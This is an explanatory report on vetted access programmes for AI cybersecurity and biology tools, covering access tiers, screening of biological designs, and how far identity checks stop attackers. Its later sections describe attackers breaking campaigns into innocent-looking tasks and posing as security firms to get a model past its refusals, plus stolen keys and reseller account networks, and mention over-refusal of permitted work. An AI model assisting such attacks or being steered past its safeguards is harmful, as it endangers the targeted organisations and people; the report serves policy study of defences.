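OpenAI publishes broader criteria than Anthropic. It weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI says a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

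### An independent bug hunter

Suppose a freelance researcher earns rewards, known as bug bounties, for finding and reporting flaws in other companies' products. She applies to Anthropic as an individual on an ordinary paid plan, with a passport and a description of her work. Links that reviewers can check, such as a public bug bounty profile, speed up the process. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and if it approves her, access on a consumer plan switches on automatically. Her independent bug bounty research counts as internal use, so she needs no further permission from Anthropic.

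She can ask Claude to help confirm that a flaw is real, but developing a full exploit or building offensive tools requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get.

OpenAI asks more of her before it starts the identity check. She needs an eligible paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a FIDO2 security key that stores a passkey (a login credential) that can't be copied. The other can be a passkey on her phone or in a password manager. OpenAI must also be able to confirm the security key's make and model, and it rejects two models made by TrustKey.

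The requirement continues after approval. If she removes her only qualifying key, she can lose access and have to repeat the identity check, which may not restore her access. If she loses every key but has saved a recovery key, she has to wait 48 hours to recover the account. These rules make it hard for a thief to take over a vetted account, but they are a lot to manage for someone without an IT department.

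Members can also lose access because of the company's mistakes. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited those users to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise approval.

If the bug hunter is approved, she can only get Blue, because OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red. This may matter more than the equivalent limit at Anthropic, where the lowest tier includes validating flaws. When Blue launched, SiliconANGLE reported that only Red supported determining whether a newly discovered flaw could be exploited. That step is central to a bug hunter's work. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of Anthropic's results, advises software teams to treat a report without a reproducible demonstration as only a candidate vulnerability.

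### A small penetration-testing firm

Now take a six-person firm that tests clients' systems. It needs Red Team Access, and for that an Enterprise or API account with Anthropic. The quickest way to qualify is with one of four credentials in the firm's own name:

- authority to assign CVE numbers, the public catalogue numbers for software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams
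- recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE number
- a testing accreditation such as CREST

The third is the easiest for a small firm, since one credited discovery is enough. A firm with none of the four must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, advertises testing services publicly and has at least two testers with offensive-security certificates. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. An experienced firm could still fail on the security controls, for example if its testers use their own laptops.

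Approval for Red Team Access doesn't by itself let the firm test its clients' networks, because every tier by default covers only work on the customer's own systems. To test a client's network, the firm must apply again, usually to run what Anthropic calls a managed service. In a managed service, only the firm's staff use the model, and the client receives finished work that staff have reviewed, never the raw output. A company officer must sign off, each service needs its own approval, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves clients without this approval can be removed from the programme.

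The firm therefore has to pass two reviews in sequence, one of which is taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that level of access while it waits.

At OpenAI, the firm can apply for Red as a business, but the terms on client work are less clear. OpenAI allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but forbids extending Daybreak to "third-party customers" or "customer-facing workflows". A penetration test for a paying client could fall under either rule. The safer route is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, whose participants include the consultancy Accenture. According to OpenAI, approved partners can use the models in security products, managed services and customer engagements. A six-person firm that doesn't get into the partner programme could still use Red for its internal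 work, but it would be unclear whether it could use Red for client work.

### A power-grid operator

Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access, its highest tier. A power grid company that wants to analyse malware on its office network or check whether a flaw affects its equipment can expect a decision on access in about two days.

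An infrastructure operator with its own red team can apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic asks every in-house team for evidence of skill and advance approval of its tests. The operator also has to name the team and its lead and document its security programme. Most companies would document theirs with an ISO 27001 certificate or an equivalent audit, but infrastructure operators can cite a security obligation that binds their sector. They also need to show their listing in a sector registry. If the operator hires outside testers, the testing firm has to apply.

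Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for work such as attacking the systems that control the grid. The operator must show that it has authority to test those systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. The review has no target date because Anthropic and the US government examine every applicant together in depth. Even a successful applicant may not use Claude to cause physical damage, so the operator's testers can look for a way into the control systems but can't go on to damage equipment.

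An operator that joined Glasswing in June follows a different path because Anthropic is moving existing members to Specialized Access. Two similar utilities could therefore end up two tiers apart if only one was a partner before October. Newcomers may also be able to get help from the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 8 October. It offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect industrial control systems.

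OpenAI has no separate tier for infrastructure. An administrator at the grid company applies for Blue or Red as any other enterprise would, and one approval covers both its ChatGPT workspace and its API account. Because the company is an organisation, it can get more access than the bug hunter, but it needs separate approval from OpenAI to use GPT-6 Cyber.

### What approval leaves in place

All three applicants may still get refusals on permitted work after they are approved. According to OpenAI, these can come from the model or from the safeguards around it, and an ambiguous request can trigger them. A legitimate tester may not be able to tell which of the two caused a refusal, but the fix depends on the cause, since switching from a standard model to a specialised one can avoid some blocks.

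CVP approval changes only the cyber safeguards. A security researcher with Specialized Access who asks about a dangerous pathogen gets the same treatment as anyone else, according to Anthropic.

Both companies also restrict how approved customers can offer the models to others. If a vetted security company put an unlocked model behind a chat window on its website, every visitor could use it with the company's permissions without being vetted. Anthropic therefore accepts applications for a product built on Defense Access only if the product's users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from reselling access or embedding it in services for others, except under the partner programme.

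These limits keep vetting meaningful, but they also determine who benefits from it. A small business with no security staff won't apply to either scheme. It depends on approved suppliers, which can share their findings more easily than they can share the tool.

### How many flaws have defenders found?

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Techzine. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

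In October Anthropic raised the total sharply, saying that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July and that its own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high. Only some partners answered the survey behind the partner figure, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be "at least five times higher", according to The Hacker News.

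That extrapolation may be too high, because partners who found many flaws may have been more willing to reply. Outsiders also can't easily check the survey total, since companies like Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without telling anyone what Claude found.

Anthropic's open-source work is easier to examine. The company scans widely used free software with Claude and reports flaws to the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after each project. It publishes the totals on a dashboard and keeps a ledger of individual findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Cornelißen give the figures for 2 November:

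| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched after the report | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

The rows aren't a strict sequence, because Anthropic sends some reports without outside review at maintainers' request. CyberScoop put the number of these at 1,129 in May. Still, most of the drop in numbers happens at checking and patching. People have checked only about one in six candidates, and maintainers have patched about one in eight reported flaws.

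*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, takes the harshest view. It calls the ratio of fixes to findings "a staggering failure", noting that between 8 September and 2 November Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and only 15 fixes to its ledger. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them.

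The critics' comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is misleading, because those findings are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. The ledger's "fixed" label is also narrower than the count of patches. The 629 patches equal about 12 percent of the 5,087 reports, which is still low.

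VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is instead evidence that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice. In November the company lowered three of its published totals for this reason.

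VulnCheck has a stronger case on quality. Anthropic's 94.2 percent "true positive rate" covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. The maintainers of curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If Glasswing partners relied on similar ratings, the figure of 33,000 serious flaws may also be too high.

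The count of two exploited flaws gives less reason than VulnCheck suggests to doubt that AI-discovered flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic implied in April. Private reporting is meant to let maintainers repair flaws before attackers learn of them, and flaws repaired that early never appear in a count of exploited ones.

### Did vetting make the difference?

The ledger provides almost no evidence for or against vetted access, because Anthropic, not approved customers, did the scanning that produced the 37,966 candidates. Few flaws have been patched because too few people are available to check and repair them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human review remains the bottleneck, and the maintainers face a similar one. Giving more vetted testers access to Mythos would add findings to the queue, but not people to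 check and repair them.

Carefully checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning project that verifies every finding first, and he reports that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. He has a stake in the comparison, and 15 projects is a small sample, but his results suggest that maintainers will act on AI-generated reports when the volume is manageable and the evidence is good.

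Vetted access should work best where the people who find a flaw also own the code. Firefox is the clearest case. With early access to a restricted model, Mozilla found 271 flaws in version 150, more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the model, because the two versions contain different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But the increase is large and Mozilla also repaired the flaws, so early access probably helped.

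Unvetted access has produced fixes too. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for business customers, ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7 in May. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as maintainers had patched through the open-source programme by November. The severity of those flaws is unknown, and Mythos may find kinds that Opus misses. But a company can evidently fix many flaws in its own code without joining the CVP. The case for the vetted tiers rests mainly on work that the public models refuse, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable or testing a live network. Neither the survey nor the ledger shows how much of that work approved users have done.

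## How would vetting work for biology?

A security tester can check an exploit by running it on a test machine, but a biologist who asks an AI tool to design a protein gets a string of letters and usually has to make the protein in a laboratory to be sure what it does. This makes dangerous outputs harder for a company to recognise. It also means that most people with a serious use for such tools already work with a laboratory, and the institution that runs it could help vet them.

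### Why biological designs are hard to screen

General models such as Claude mostly answer biology questions in words, which a safeguard classifier can screen. Biological design tools are specialised systems that generate sequences for proteins or whole genomes. Feldman, Feldman and Anton argue in *Know Your Scientist* (2026) that current filters can't reliably identify dangerous sequences. A common method, the homology search, looks for similarities to known pathogens, so it can catch a close copy of a known threat but not a design unlike anything in its database. Software that predicts a protein's function from its sequence is also incomplete, and no current method reliably predicts whether a new sequence would cause disease.

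The kind of content scoring that Linder and colleagues recommend for cybersecurity is hard to apply to biology, because a company can't score the harm of a sequence whose function it can't predict.

Besides the model's output, the risk depends on the user's expertise, how accessible the model is, and whether the user can physically carry out a design, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review classes protein design as a moderate risk on its own, and a greater one when the user can also get DNA made, is an insider, or has a system that runs experiments autonomously.

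In 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). It couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Proof that the users were scientists would not have settled the question, because Anthropic needed to know what the research was for. A colleague or employer is more likely to know that than an AI company.

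### Institutions that vouch for researchers

Feldman and colleagues propose that researchers apply through their own institution instead of directly to the host, the organisation that runs the AI tool. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role and vouches that the proposed use is legitimate. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, which could include universities, government laboratories, hospital research centres and companies' research divisions.

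Hosts would require more from institutions seeking access to riskier tools. Access to a small protein model might require little vetting, while a model that can design genomes from scratch might be open only to institutions with proven oversight and a clear need. Evidence of oversight could include a biosafety committee, which reviews hazardous experiments, or a record of complying with the rules attached to government research grants.

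The United States already delegates some decisions in this way. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which dangerous pathogens and toxins to regulate and who may not handle them, and registered institutions control daily access. The Justice Department also assesses the security risk posed by individuals. The voluntary version of *Know Your Scientist* is less strict, because its only equivalent to this assessment is checking names against lists. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the government could vet users of the riskiest models, but they expect this to be the hardest option to set up.

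Independent researchers, visiting scholars and outside collaborators could ask an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would submit the request, vet the person and the project, and take responsibility for ongoing oversight. Any misuse would damage the sponsor's standing with hosts.

Feldman and colleagues regard a refusal to sponsor someone as a further signal of risk. The signal seems weak, because a university that could lose access for its own staff has good reason to turn away even harmless strangers, especially if it gains nothing from their work.

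### Two researchers, one flagged sequence

After approval, the host screens the sequences that researchers generate and compares any worrying ones with the purpose they declared. Suppose a researcher developing influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the declared purpose, and the work continues. Now suppose similar sequences come from a researcher who said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes (the small genomes in the cell's energy-producing structures). That project doesn't explain the sequences, so the host escalates the review and may freeze the output in the meantime.

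Vetting relies heavily on what users declare, and a malicious user who knew the rules would declare vaccine research. Vouching makes that lie harder to sustain than it would be in a chat window or on a web form, because someone at the institution has to confirm the project, and colleagues would probably know whether the laboratory works on influenza. The check still depends on how much the person confirming the project knows about it, and a busy administrator may approve whatever a senior professor submits.

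The host also monitors each account over time. Repeated flags, unusual access patterns and drift from the stated research goals count toward a threshold that triggers a review. Under the proposal, a person must look at the case before anyone is suspended, because the mitochondrial researcher, for example, may have joined a virology project and forgotten to update the form.

Vouching, screening and monitoring compensate for one another's weaknesses less fully than Feldman and colleagues say, because screening uses the same homology searches that they criticise. A dangerous design unlike any known pathogen would raise no flag, so it would not add to the flag count that monitoring relies on. For the novel threats that motivate the proposal, protection would have to come mostly from vouching, the deterrent effect of being traceable, and any signs of misuse in users' behaviour.

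The risk review counts access to DNA synthesis and insider status as reasons for more concern, but both are common among people whom institutions would vouch for. Someone with an affiliation probably has a legitimate use for the tool, but may also have the means to build what it designs. Feldman and colleagues accept that a genuine employee could misuse the tools slowly and carefully, and that a state could set up a front institution. They think the scheme works best against people acting alone.

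### Shared exclusion lists

The proposal uses two kinds of exclusion list, one of which governments already maintain. Hosts would refuse anyone on the US lists of sanctioned people, foreign terrorist organisations and restricted trading partners, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

The other, a registry shared among hosts, would be new. A host that revoked a user's or institution's access for misuse would add the name to the registry for other hosts to consult. Otherwise a banned user could move to a competitor the same day, and a host might hesitate to ban a customer it would lose to a competitor. An institution could also lose access for all its researchers if it repeatedly vouched for people who caused trouble or failed to deal with misconduct. If the major hosts all enforced that decision, the institution would be cut off from most hosted design tools, which would give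 it a strong reason to vet carefully.

A shared registry would spread mistakes as easily as warnings. Feldman and colleagues praise banking rules for using objective criteria instead of judgements about who seems trustworthy, and a criminal conviction meets that standard. A host's finding that someone's outputs were "inconsistent with declared research purposes" is much closer to a judgement. The proposal also leaves appeals to each host, so a researcher wrongly banned by one host might have to persuade several others to restore access.

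The registry also wouldn't reveal a project that someone had split across several hosts, because it would share bans but not requests. If no single host saw enough to justify a ban, the registry would have no ban to share.

### How does this compare with checking individuals?

Institutional vouching would divide the work differently from a scheme that checks individuals directly, such as Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier.

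| | Company checks individuals | Institution vouches |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees identity documents | The company or its contractor | The institution, which often has them already |
| Who holds records of use | The company | The host |
| Who bears the blame for a bad approval | Mainly the company | The institution and the host |
| Who is locked out | People without accepted documents | People without a trusted institution or a sponsor |

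Vouching helps protect privacy because researchers don't have to send a passport scan to every host. But hosts would still need names to check against the exclusion lists, and they would keep logs linking each person to the designs they generated. Those logs may be more sensitive than a passport for a scientist with an unpublished discovery. The institution would also learn which tools its staff want and why, which could be awkward for someone planning to leave and start a company.

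Hosts gain most from the change in who bears the blame. Feldman and colleagues give this as a reason for hosts to adopt the scheme, since it reduces their "risk exposure" and spares them from predicting which proteins are dangerous. Institutions take on more work and risk in return for access that some of their researchers already have. Under the proposal, hosts remain responsible for deciding which institutions to trust and for monitoring misuse that an institution can't see.

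How vetting affects unaffiliated people depends on the tool. Feldman and colleagues argue that someone outside cutting-edge research and without an institution has little reason to use software that could design a pandemic pathogen. That is convincing for the most dangerous design tools. They contrast these with general-purpose language models, which much of the population uses legitimately. A retired biologist analysing public data or a student learning bioinformatics has good reason to ask a general model about genes, and neither needs a laboratory.

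### Would it add much friction?

*Know Your Scientist* is an untested proposal, so its claim that "friction is minimal" rests on argument. Feldman and colleagues reason that researchers already get institutional approval for experiments and grants, so one more request would be a small addition, and most would then work without interruption. They also point out that banks check every customer and still process huge numbers of payments.

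The claim is plausible for the initial request, at least at a large university with staff who handle such forms. It is less plausible for what follows, because the influenza researcher in the example would trigger flags by doing normal work, and the proposal doesn't specify how long a review may take.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 approved researchers each generate 200 designs a month and the software flags 1 percent. Reviewers would then face 20,000 flags a month. At ten minutes each, that is about 3,300 hours, or roughly 20 full-time staff who understand virology. The host could reduce the load by clearing the vaccine project once and ignoring similar flags afterwards, but then a dishonest member of that project would face much less scrutiny. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that hosts would have to adjust the thresholds with experience.

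Whether researchers would find vetting an improvement or a burden also depends on what they use now. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Those researchers could find a form and an occasional review a relief, but the same process would add work for someone who uses an open design tool today.

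### Life-science access programmes in 2026

*BioTIER* (July 2026), a benchmark that tests which biology questions models refuse, notes that neighbouring fields check institutional affiliation but that nobody has "systematically deployed" such checks for AI biosecurity. It lists obstacles including shared logins, forged credentials, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent. It also suggests restricting some content about the most dangerous pathogens even for verified researchers.

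AI companies have begun to build their own programmes. OpenAI's programmes come closest to institutional vouching, because organisations apply and then take responsibility for their staff. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The organisation needs channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

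The contract puts more of the risk on the organisation than *Know Your Scientist* does. If someone uses the organisation's access in breach of the terms and a third party suffers harm, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, including legal fees. Government bodies that can't legally accept this clause are exempt. OpenAI can also suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. A large drug company can bear these risks more easily than a small research charity.

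OpenAI restricts its specialised life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, more tightly. When it launched the model in April, OpenAI limited access to selected enterprise customers that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* calls this a limited release to eligible institutions and warns that some applicants may have to wait. A related programme, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, is for government partners and vetted developers who build defences against biological threats.

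Anthropic started from a stricter position. In August, it confirmed in *Expanding support for scientists* that its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, leaving biologists and chemists with its Opus models. The company was working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. It didn't say how many people had enrolled or what they had to prove.

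Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that the two, released in September, are the same model with different safeguards. Whether the model helps a biologist therefore depends only on the access that biologist has been granted.

The August announcement also included a small working example of delegated vetting. Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institute verifies their position once, and can then add the laboratory's other researchers. The scheme makes access cheaper but doesn't loosen restrictions, so Fable still blocked these scientists' professional biology questions. Anthropic evidently wants something stronger than a laboratory head's word before it lifts those restrictions.

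Google DeepMind restricts its protein design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). None of the three companies appears to have published approval rates, waiting times or how much misuse its vetting has caught, so the programmes show that companies can run organisational vetting for biology, but not yet how well it works.

### Open tools and DNA orders

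Most biological design tools don't restrict who can use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 of them in which only 3 percent had safeguards of any kind. Another study it cites rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools fell into both categories. The study counted accessibility towards misuse potential, which accounts for some of the overlap. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme can't cover open tools and conclude that developers must keep the tools it applies to closed.

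*BioFirewall* (2026) presents prototype software for managing access to hosted tools. The software screens each design, then uses the result and the user's access tier to decide what to release. No tier unlocks a design that the screen rejects outright. The software also checks for dangerous designs that a user has split across several requests, and attaches a signed record of the screening result to each design. However, it cannot establish who deserves which tier, because it has an interface for a credential-checking service but no service connected to it. Institutions that vouch for their researchers could provide that verification.

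DNA synthesis companies can catch some designs from open tools at a later stage, when laboratories order the DNA. A design must be made into DNA to have any physical effect, and many laboratories order theirs from these companies. Under US guidance from 2024, the companies should compare orders with databases of worrying sequences and verify their customers' identities. Feldman and colleagues describe their proposal as the "logical upstream extension" of this, since it would add similar checks when someone designs a sequence.

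Vetting at the design stage would add less if synthesis companies checked every order well. Feldman and colleagues reply that people can share designs privately, build up dangerous knowledge without ordering anything, or buy DNA abroad. They proposed vetting because screening based on similarity can miss rewritten versions of known sequences, and the risk review gives rewriting techniques a high rating for the same reason. When screening misses a sequence, the synthesis company has only its customer check to rely on. A signed record from the design stage could help by showing which tool produced the sequence and under what level of access, but only if hosts and synthesis companies agreed on a common format and treated orders without a record with more suspicion.

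## How far does verification stop attackers?

A check stops an attacker when getting past it, or finding another tool, takes more money or effort than the attack is worth to them. Asking for a passport may be enough to stop a bored teenager, but an intelligence service can issue its own passports.

### Which attackers does a check stop?

Checks work best against casual offenders. Someone who wants to break into a school website or a former employer's email usually has little money or patience for it and good reason to stay anonymous. Such people used to matter less because they lacked the skill to do much damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, suggests that this has changed. A political activist with stolen API keys, several unconnected criminals and a state spy each attacked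 many victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. If AI supplies the skill, keeping out unskilled people prevents more harm than it used to.

Organised criminals who operate on a large scale can afford to buy a verified account, and they also know how to steal one. For example, Anthropic describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands payment for not publishing it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

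Attackers may also have real professional credentials. One claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. A public bounty profile speeds up an individual's application for Anthropic's Defense Access, so evidence meant to identify honest researchers could also help an extortionist.

Verification is least effective against states, which can produce genuine documents for invented people, or register a company and wait a year for it to look established. Anthropic links one group in its report to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its AI agents kept rebuilding its malware until security products no longer detected it. A group with those skills can also prepare a convincing application for access. Vetting still hinders states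 somewhat, because a reviewer who exposes one front company can look for others with the same directors, address or payment details.

An insider at an approved firm doesn't have to defeat the AI company's check. Anthropic leaves background checks on testers to their employers, and employers have often failed to spot impostors. CrowdStrike (2025), a security company, reported that attackers linked to North Korea had infiltrated more than 320 companies with the help of generative AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case study of North Korean IT workers who used AI to get jobs fraudulently. A state that can't build a convincing front company might place someone in a real one. The rules that help against insiders, such as limits on the number of users, advance sign-off for each test, and monitoring, apply after approval. Vetting customers also doesn't stop an AI company's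 own agents from misbehaving.

### Stolen, resold and false accounts

Attackers who can't pass a check can use the account of someone who has. ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys for AI services during several intrusions. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Theft also makes attackers harder to identify, because the name on file is the account holder's.

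Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who supply it anyway. They spread their customers' requests over networks of fraudulent accounts, some with Anthropic and some with the cloud companies that also offer Claude. One network had more than 20,000 accounts, and when Anthropic bans an account, another replaces it. In *Free tokens for sale*, the login-security company Okta found that Chinese-language sellers appear to outnumber English-language criminal ones and to operate on a much larger scale. Many of their buyers are probably ordinary programmers, but a reseller who doesn't check its customers will also serve attackers.

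In April 2026, Anthropic introduced identity checks for some accounts, which Okta presents as part of the industry's response to fraudulent registration. Such checks should hurt resellers more than lone attackers, because a reseller needs thousands of identities and a lone attacker may need only one. If a usable identity cost $20 (an invented price), a reseller would pay $400,000 to replace 20,000 accounts, while a lone attacker would pay $20. The checks would hurt lone attackers more if they also made resold access scarce or expensive.

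The security rules in the vetted programmes address different parts of this problem.

| Problem | Rules that help | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Phishing-resistant login, such as a security key | Malware on the user's own computer |
| Stolen API key | Weekly replacement, a list of approved internet addresses, or a ban on keys | A thief who is still inside the customer's network |
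| Resale through many accounts | Identity checks, one account per person | Real people who rent out their identities |
| An approved customer who shares access | User limits, company-managed devices, monitoring | Occasional sharing that looks like normal work |
| False identity | Live selfie, business records, client references | Front companies with real paperwork |

A security key protects an account from thieves, but it doesn't stop the owner from handing the key over. Replacing API keys weekly would have cut the ShinyHunters attacker's three weeks of access to one at most, unless the attacker could take the new key from the same place.

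### Would a check have changed the outcome?

The best-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the rest. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing and testing an exploit, and a person then reviewed the result in two to ten minutes.

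The operators' software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic had no vetting programme for security work at the time, so the operators' claim to work for security firms only had to get past the model. Today, an ordinary account would face much stricter blocks on offensive work. To get Red Team Access, a fake security firm would need a convincing record of staff, clients and past work.

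A state could assemble all that, but it would take months, and the group would have to start again after every ban. So vetting would probably have delayed the campaign or pushed it to another company's model. A passport check without stricter blocks on unvetted accounts would have done much less, because the group could have supplied passports. Monitoring ended the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and banned the accounts over the next ten days as it identified them.

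A year later, an attacker broke into a series of South Korean financial companies. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports that regulators confirmed incidents at 16 companies, which exposed the personal data of roughly 100,000 people. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign to servers where the attacker had left AI chat logs in open folders.

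The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses a language model to carry out penetration tests. ARTEX ran mainly on a Chinese model, DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with two other models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Grok 4.6 from the American company xAI. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and can work with other companies' models, so its use doesn't prove that Anthropic's model took part in the break-ins. The attacker did ask Claude where to sell the stolen data.

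An identity check at Anthropic would almost certainly not have prevented these intrusions, and one at DeepSeek might not have either. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's researchers, who think the attacker probably reached the model through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek would have verified the reseller and learned nothing about the attacker. ARTEX's developer stopped releasing public versions after the attacks, according to *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). But other people had already made their own versions of the code, and Bot Mutiny reports that English and Korean ones are still available.

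Identity records might have helped investigators after the breaches. CrowdStrike's best clue was a CV the attacker had asked Claude to write, which pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China. But *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a date of birth the attacker had given earlier didn't match, and a man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. A verified name on an AI account could have confirmed or ruled out this suspect if the attacker had opened the account directly and under their own name.

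The case casts doubt on the idea that a check reliably stops unskilled people. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI now lets people hack "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). When Moon asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, he replied, "All of it." But the attacker was persistent enough to set up servers and combine several models. Someone that persistent can also find a reseller. Meyers also blamed the victims' security. At several of the companies, the attacker got in through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, which tests of the core banking system would have missed.

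The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a similar pattern across many sectors. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) warned about attackers using software like ARTEX. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen this rise since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to the wide availability of such software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It named five programs similar to ARTEX and found that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new.

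Identity checks can make resale harder, but some of the resellers' customers would then turn to open models, so the number of attacks prevented depends on how much worse those models are.

### When excluded attackers use another model

The earlier worked example, with a million applicants, counted only the harm that a malicious user could not have done with another tool. To see how much difference this makes, let *h* instead be all the harm that each excluded attacker would have done with the company's model. Let *s* be the share of excluded attackers who can do the same harm with an open-weight model. The harm averted then shrinks by the factor 1 − *s*, and vetting is better than open access when

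95(1 − *s*)*h* > 199,980*b* + 1,000,000*c*

where *b* is still the benefit lost for each legitimate user excluded and *c* the privacy cost to each applicant. With the same invented costs as before ($10 and $1), the break-even harm per attacker is about $31,600 if nobody can switch. It doubles to $63,200 if half of them can, and at *s* = 0.9 it rises tenfold, to about $316,000.

This assumes that attackers who switch can do just as much harm with the open model. If 90 percent of excluded attackers switch but can do only half as much harm with it, vetting still averts 55 percent of the harm, and the threshold is about $57,400.

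As open models improve, the case for vetting weakens compared with open access but strengthens compared with closing the capability to everyone. In the example, vetting admits five malicious users, who add less harm if most of them could have used an open model anyway. At *s* = 0.9, vetting is better than closure if *h* is below about $14 million, compared with $1.4 million when nobody can switch.

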